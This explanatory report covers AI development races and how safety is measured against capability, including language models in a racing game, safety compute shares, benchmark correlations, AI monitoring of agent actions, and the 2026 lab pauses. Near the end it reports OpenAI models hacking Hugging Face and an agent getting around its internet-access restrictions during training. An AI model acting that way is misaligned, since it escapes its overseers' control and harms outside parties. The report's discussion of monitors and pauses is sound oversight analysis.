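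Players' attitudes to risk explained even less of their behaviour. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Their choice of gamble did not predict how often they played unsafe.

Position in the race predicts unsafe moves somewhat better, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.113). The effect also appeared only when both players had just played safe. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were if anything more likely to play unsafe again. This may be because unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many who are inclined to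 play unsafe anyway.

Position has slightly more support than the other two explanations, because it remains significant in the fullest regression and the level of risk does not. But the best predictor was the rival's last move. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Some of this effect may come from pairs that were aggressive throughout. When the analysis gave each pair its own baseline, the effect on players who had just played safe fell by more than half and was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). The findings on position and on the rival's last move are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their registered predictions had failed.

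The experiment also gives a rough test of risk compensation, because a lower maximum risk resembles a breakthrough that makes unsafe development less dangerous. Multiplying the maximum risk by the share of unsafe moves gives an average risk of about 33.5 percent in the 60 percent group and 6.4 percent in the 10 percent group. The lower figure would have been 5.6 percent if both groups had played unsafe equally often, so the extra unsafe play cancelled only about 3 percent of the safety gain. In Gan's model of competing labs, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain from more productive safety research. However, even playing unsafe in every round of the experiment would have cancelled only about 16 percent.

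### Seeing the rival

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, though Emery and colleagues found this only when a small lead is close to decisive. In this game, a lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so both models suggest that players would be safer if they could not see each other's progress. The experiment can't test this because every player saw everything. A test would need some pairs in which neither player sees the other's progress.

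Players tend to copy each other, so they are more likely to make an unsafe move after seeing one and more likely to stay safe after seeing a safe move. Firms that can watch each other also hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

The players also could not misjudge each other. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a developer who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability. Emery and colleagues give the Manhattan Project as an example. Some of its physicists feared a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but the government went ahead, partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb.

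### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, a team that included both experimenters, published a study of language models playing the same game. Each of seven models played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People played unsafe 56 percent of the time.

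The averages hide large differences in how the players responded to risk. These are the shares of unsafe moves for people and for the five models with published figures at each level:

| Maximum risk | People (from round 2) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
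| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on almost every move when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. If both players always make the same move, these choices also earn them the most. Over nine rounds at a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players can expect 61 units each and two safe players 59. At 90 percent, two unsafe players can expect only 7 each, and two safe players still 59. But a model's copy is likely to make the same choices as the model, which might play differently against a company running another model.

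People's choices were also more varied. When Pham and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group similar races, people's races fell into all eleven groups and Claude Opus 5's into only two. Some difference is expected, since 340 different people should vary more than 60 runs of one model. But it means that simulations using copies of one model are a poor substitute for a human population, even if the averages match.

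The study also included races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16.2 percent of the time with three players, 26.8 percent with four and 21.9 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. These figures can't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed too. The players still divide 4 units a round, so when everyone plays safe, each player earns 0.33 units with three players, earns nothing with four and loses 0.2 units with five.

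The prompt affected unsafe play more than the number of players did. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt and varied the executive's willingness to take risks across six levels. Going from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People averaged between 49 and 62 percent unsafe play, whichever gamble they had chosen. Because the wording of the prompt largely determines the result, the experiment provides little evidence about any attitude to risk the model has of its own.

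It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race in only 22 percent of cases and calculated expected earnings in 17 percent. Its share of unsafe moves also ranged from zero to about 33 percent depending on the story around the game, even though the rules stayed the same. The stronger models may be more consistent, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

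### The limits of a laboratory race

The largest difference between this game and most race models is that a setback affects only the player who suffers it. The same is true of the parent model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), where only the risk-taking players lose their benefits in a disaster. A catastrophe from advanced AI would also harm careful developers.

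Sharing the harm could change behaviour in either direction. People might take fewer risks if a stranger would suffer too. But caution would protect them less, because the rival's choices could still make them lose everything. In the earlier example with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player could avoid all risk by staying half a step behind. If a single draw at 90 percent instead decided the outcome for both players, staying behind would be worth 0.86 units on average and tying would be worth 6, so the player would do better to race. The firms in the model that UChicago Harris describes keep racing for a similar reason.

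The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe moves earn at least 1.4 units more than safe ones in every round, and some people might have chosen them for the extra earnings alone.

The stakes were also small. A player who lost everything in the race lost a little over £2 and still received the fixed payment. That might make players more careless than the head of an AI company would be, or less desperate to win.

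An anonymous person making about nine choices in an experiment has little in common with an organisation. A company has employees who object, customers who leave and regulators who investigate, but it also has investors who want growth. Role-playing games are closer to this setting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that races emerged between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states. Companies were especially likely to race when governments gave them broad freedom and ignored the risks. But the games had no controlled comparisons, so the results can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of players' expectations of an AI race.

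For ratio models, the experiments test only the assumption that developers give up safety to keep up with rivals. The game has no stock of safety knowledge. Players can't do research that makes later moves safer, and risk depends on the share of unsafe moves, not on how far the technology has advanced. Researchers can easily use such a game to compare rules. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown to see whether any of them stops one unsafe move from provoking another.

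## Measuring safety against capability in practice

Nobody has yet measured the ratio of safety to capability at a real AI company. Companies can count the computing power, staff and money they put into safety work, and researchers can test the results, for instance by checking how often a model helps with harmful requests. These measures don't capture safety knowledge (S) directly, but each gives some idea of whether it is keeping up with capability.

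### What goes into safety research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides the most detailed recent figure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work accounted for about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. If all the rest counts as capability research, capability received about 16 times as much compute as safety.

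Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise. The company runs its compute as a single pool, and Gan notes that the 6 percent figure is based on best-effort labels for one week. The choice of week could matter a great deal. If safety work uses 6 units out of 100 and a large training run then adds 50 units to the total, safety's share drops to 4 percent even though safety work still uses 6 units.

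The share of staff working on safety depends even more on how safety is defined. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on alignment, 50 on security and 100 on testing models before release. The share is 5 percent if only alignment counts as safety and 20 percent if all three do.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. This estimate covers the whole field, but counting papers gives minor and major results equal weight and misses research that companies don't publish.

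*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), an article in the SMU Law Review, claims that AI labs invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in making systems powerful than in making them safe. The abstract gives no data or source. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), calls safety investment "anemic" but gives no ratio. Anthropic's 16 to 1 is near the bottom of the claimed range, though it measures compute at one company rather than spending. A ratio of 100 to 1 would mean a safety share of about 1 percent. The claim may be right for some companies, but it is better treated as an assertion than as a measurement.

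Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want a tax credit for safety research, which would give companies a financial stake in how safety research is defined. A company could then raise its reported safety spending by relabelling work it was already doing. Arbel (2025) recognises this problem in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* and suggests that the tax authority require detailed documentation of safety work.

The two best-known targets are much higher than any of these figures, but they are shares of different things.

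| Figure or target | Safety's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI research and development |
| Bengio and colleagues' estimate | 1–3% | AI publications |
| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel | About 9% to less than 1% | Investment in capability and safety, with no stated method |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute it had secured by then, over four years |
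| Bengio and colleagues' target | At least 33% | Research budgets, counting ethical use as well as safety |

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence and pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team never received the promised 20 percent.

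Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share of compute would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only compute the company had already secured. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity for four years while its total capacity doubled every year, safety's share would have fallen from 20 percent to 1.25 percent. Safety would have received 3.7 percent of the total compute over the whole period.

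That is close to what Anthropic's figure implies. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share still held in July 2026, 6 percent of research compute would be 3.6 percent of the company's total compute.

The one-third target avoids this problem because the amount it requires grows with the budget. If the target applied to compute, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold. Under Gan's assumption of diminishing returns, the company's safety research would then advance only about 70 percent faster. Nobody knows whether real returns are better or worse, so safety's share can indicate a company's effort but not how much it is learning.

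### Safety scores that rise with capability

Test scores measure results, but they may not solve this problem. A more capable model may do better on a safety test simply because it is better at tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) investigates this possibility. The title refers to passing off capability gains as safety progress.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. This score was the weighted average that best captured the differences between models, known as the first principal component. The paper then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked the capability score and how closely it tracked training compute.

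Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) did not rise with capability in the same way, and neither did good behaviour on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that records how often a model acts unethically to reach its goals. On WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

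Two measures of the same property could differ in how closely they tracked capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80 percent of the time when it claims to be 80 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for getting more answers right, and it tracked capability very closely, while calibration error, which measures only whether confidence matches accuracy, did not.

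Given this correlation, one way to look for real safety progress is to subtract the safety gain that capability predicts. Suppose a safety score normally rises by 0.8 points for each point of capability. If a new model gains 20 points of capability and 18 points of safety, capability alone predicts 16 of the 18, so at most 2 points are evidence of better safety methods. If a second model gains 6 points of safety and no capability, all 6 points are evidence of better methods, even though the first model's safety gain is three times as large.

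If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, they can't show whether safety research contributed anything beyond ordinary progress. The benchmark can still be useful, because users benefit if more capable models really do give fewer false answers. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test of something irrelevant could also have one.

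The difference in refusals that *The Alignment Veto* measured did not simply follow a model's size either, but more refusals are not always safer.

None of these scores reflects how much harm a failure would do. Suppose one model resists 98 percent of attacks and its successor resists 99 percent. The failure rate has halved, but if a successful attack on the newer model does ten times as much damage, the expected damage from the same number of attacks is five times as large. A safety score is therefore useful in a ratio model only when read alongside what the AI system could do if its safeguards failed.

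### The 45-degree rule

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, proposes that developers raise safety and capability together. The name refers to a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, where balanced progress follows a 45-degree line. The "law" is advice to developers rather than an observed pattern.

The rule's meaning depends on the scale of the graph. Suppose capability starts at 100 and safety at 20. On linear axes, a 45-degree line represents a gap model, in which both gain the same number of units. When capability reaches 200, safety reaches 120, and the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.6. On logarithmic axes, the same line represents a ratio model, in which both grow by the same percentage, so safety reaches only 40 and the ratio stays at 0.2.

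The paper also sorts AI research using a version of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from noticing associations to intervening and then to imagining what would have happened otherwise. It defines five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. These levels help specify what a system has to be trusted with. An AI that acts on its own, for example, needs more than accurate perception. But the levels are ranked without any measure of the distance between them, so they can't show whether progress is following a 45-degree line.

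*SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that the same laboratory trained with this rule in mind. The developers started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles text and images. They first used reinforcement learning to strengthen its general abilities and then trained it for safety and capability together, using automatic checkers to score its answers. They report that its scores on safety benchmarks rose by about 47 percent on average over the original model, without a loss of general capability. They also found that training the model to reason more briefly helped make it safer.

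Like the work by Sun and colleagues on the alignment tax, this is evidence that safety training need not make a model less capable. It is much weaker evidence that safety can keep pace with capability over many generations. It compares two versions of one model, and percentage growth in a test score can't continue for long. A score that rises from 60 to 88 has grown by 47 percent, but it can't do so again if the maximum is 100. Capability has no such ceiling, so researchers would have to keep making the safety tests harder and find a way to compare old scores with new ones.

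### Whether AI speeds up safety research as much

If AI systems speed up capability research more than safety research, the ratio could worsen even if every company continued to devote the same share of its resources to safety. Anthropic has published evidence on both kinds of research, but it was measuring its own work.

On the safety side, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. After a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with the 23 percent that two human researchers had closed in a week.

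The result shows how much parallel work can help. If the 800 hours were spread evenly, each copy worked about 89 hours, or less than four days without breaks. If the two people worked 40 hours each, they closed about 0.29 points of the gap per hour, compared with 0.12 for the AI agents. The agents closed more of the gap mainly because they worked ten times as many hours, at about $22.50 an hour. The comparison is rough because the last part of a gap may be harder to close than the first.

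The problem also had a numerical score, so the agents could check whether an idea worked. Cotton-Barratt expects capability research to be automated first because its results are easier to score, and this demonstration does not contradict him. It shows that AI can speed up the part of safety research that has a good metric. It can't show whether AI would be as useful for deciding what to measure, or for finding out whether a model is deceiving its testers.

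Anthropic's September report also introduced an R&D Automation Index, which covers research and development more broadly. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate how much of the work Claude did. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. No measured part of the work was fully autonomous.

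That single figure can't show whether safety researchers get as much help as their colleagues. A second figure in the report, about 12 percent, might help answer this, but press accounts disagree about what it means. Mint and Business Today interpret it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. If so, safety's share of AI-driven research is twice its share of research overall, which would suggest that automation favours safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute used for all AI-driven work, in which case it would not measure anything about safety.

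The evidence on capability is better because outsiders have examined it. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was also about a doubling, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

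Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. It also warned that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement.

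The growth rates from the report's first example, with a starting ratio of 1, illustrate the effect of a doubling. "Twice as fast" here means two years' growth in one year.

| | Safety growth in a year | Capability growth in a year | S/C after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 20% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Capability twice as fast | 20% | 125% | 0.53 |
| Both twice as fast | 44% | 125% | 0.64 |
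| Capability twice as fast, safety 3.2 times as fast | 80% | 125% | 0.80 |

If safety is already falling behind capability, doubling the speed of both kinds of research makes the ratio fall faster, because two years of decline happen in one. While capability research runs at double speed, safety research would have to speed up 3.2 times to keep the yearly decline at its old rate, and about 4.4 times to stop it. A finding that AI helps both kinds of research equally would therefore not reassure someone concerned with how far the ratio falls each calendar year.

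More AI research also means more activity to oversee. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 were flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so roughly one transcript in every one to two million reached a person.

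Anthropic could track these figures over time, which makes them more practical than an abstract index of safety. But a low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most violations. To tell the difference, testers would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitor detects.

### How far outsiders can check

In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended larger staff surveys with more precise answer options, and indicators that give earlier warning.

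The November study gave METR far more access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, publishing a measurement of capability progress can cause capability spillover. Giving evaluators confidential access avoids some of that problem, but everyone else then has to trust their judgement.

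Anthropic also uses the rate of progress as a trigger for safety measures. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) explains that the company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The company names a level of capability and the protections that should exist when it gets there, so nobody has to calculate S/C.

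Someone has to decide when the company has crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast instead of waiting for test results allows safety measures to start before the faster research begins.

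### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

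In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it set no date for this.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It evidently did not stop developing stronger models, because The Indian Express reports that one of the unreleased models METR examined finished training in August or September and another in September or October.

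These pauses could reduce risk in different ways. Stopping agents from using tools removes some state hazard at once, because an agent that isn't running can't attack anything. Stopping a training run delays the next gain in capability but doesn't reduce the risk from models already in use. Halting an evaluation prevents accidents during the test, but people also learn less about the model.

The lengths of the pauses don't show where the staff and compute went, which affects whether safety keeps any gain if capability later catches up. Suppose a two-week pause stops half of a company's capability work. If safety work continues as usual, it makes two weeks of progress while capability makes one, so safety gains a week. If the company then uses spare compute to make up the lost week of capability work, the gain disappears. But if the company also moves enough people to make safety work 50 percent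 faster during the pause, safety makes three weeks of progress and keeps a one-week gain even after capability catches up.

IFP proposes defining pacing by where resources go. Once automated research crosses a danger threshold, incentives would move compute and staff from that research into either making it safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The second option also slows capability, but it adds little to safety knowledge unless researchers learn something from how customers use the models. A company could therefore be pacing in IFP's sense without doing any more safety research than before.

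To find out whether a pause improved the ratio, an outsider would need the same measure of safety work from before and after the pause. Anthropic took its 6 percent snapshot in July, before it announced its pause, so a second snapshot with the same labels would show whether the share had changed. The outsider would also need to know how much capability advanced over the same months, including in unreleased models. It would be hardest to find out how much the extra safety work reduced the danger. Gan wants to measure this as the rate at which particular safety work lowers the assessed hazard, rather than by publications or test results.

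An auditor would also have to check whether the safety work made the models more capable. Gan tested how much the risk of catastrophe rises when a regulator sets compute shares without knowing how safety research works. In his main comparison, if safety work didn't advance capability, uncertainty about its productivity and other features added at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk. If safety work did advance capability, not knowing this added as much as 5.9 points, because a regulator who knew could have required more safety work for the same delay and loss of services. These figures depend on his assumptions, but they suggest that checking whether safety compute is labeled correctly is not enough.
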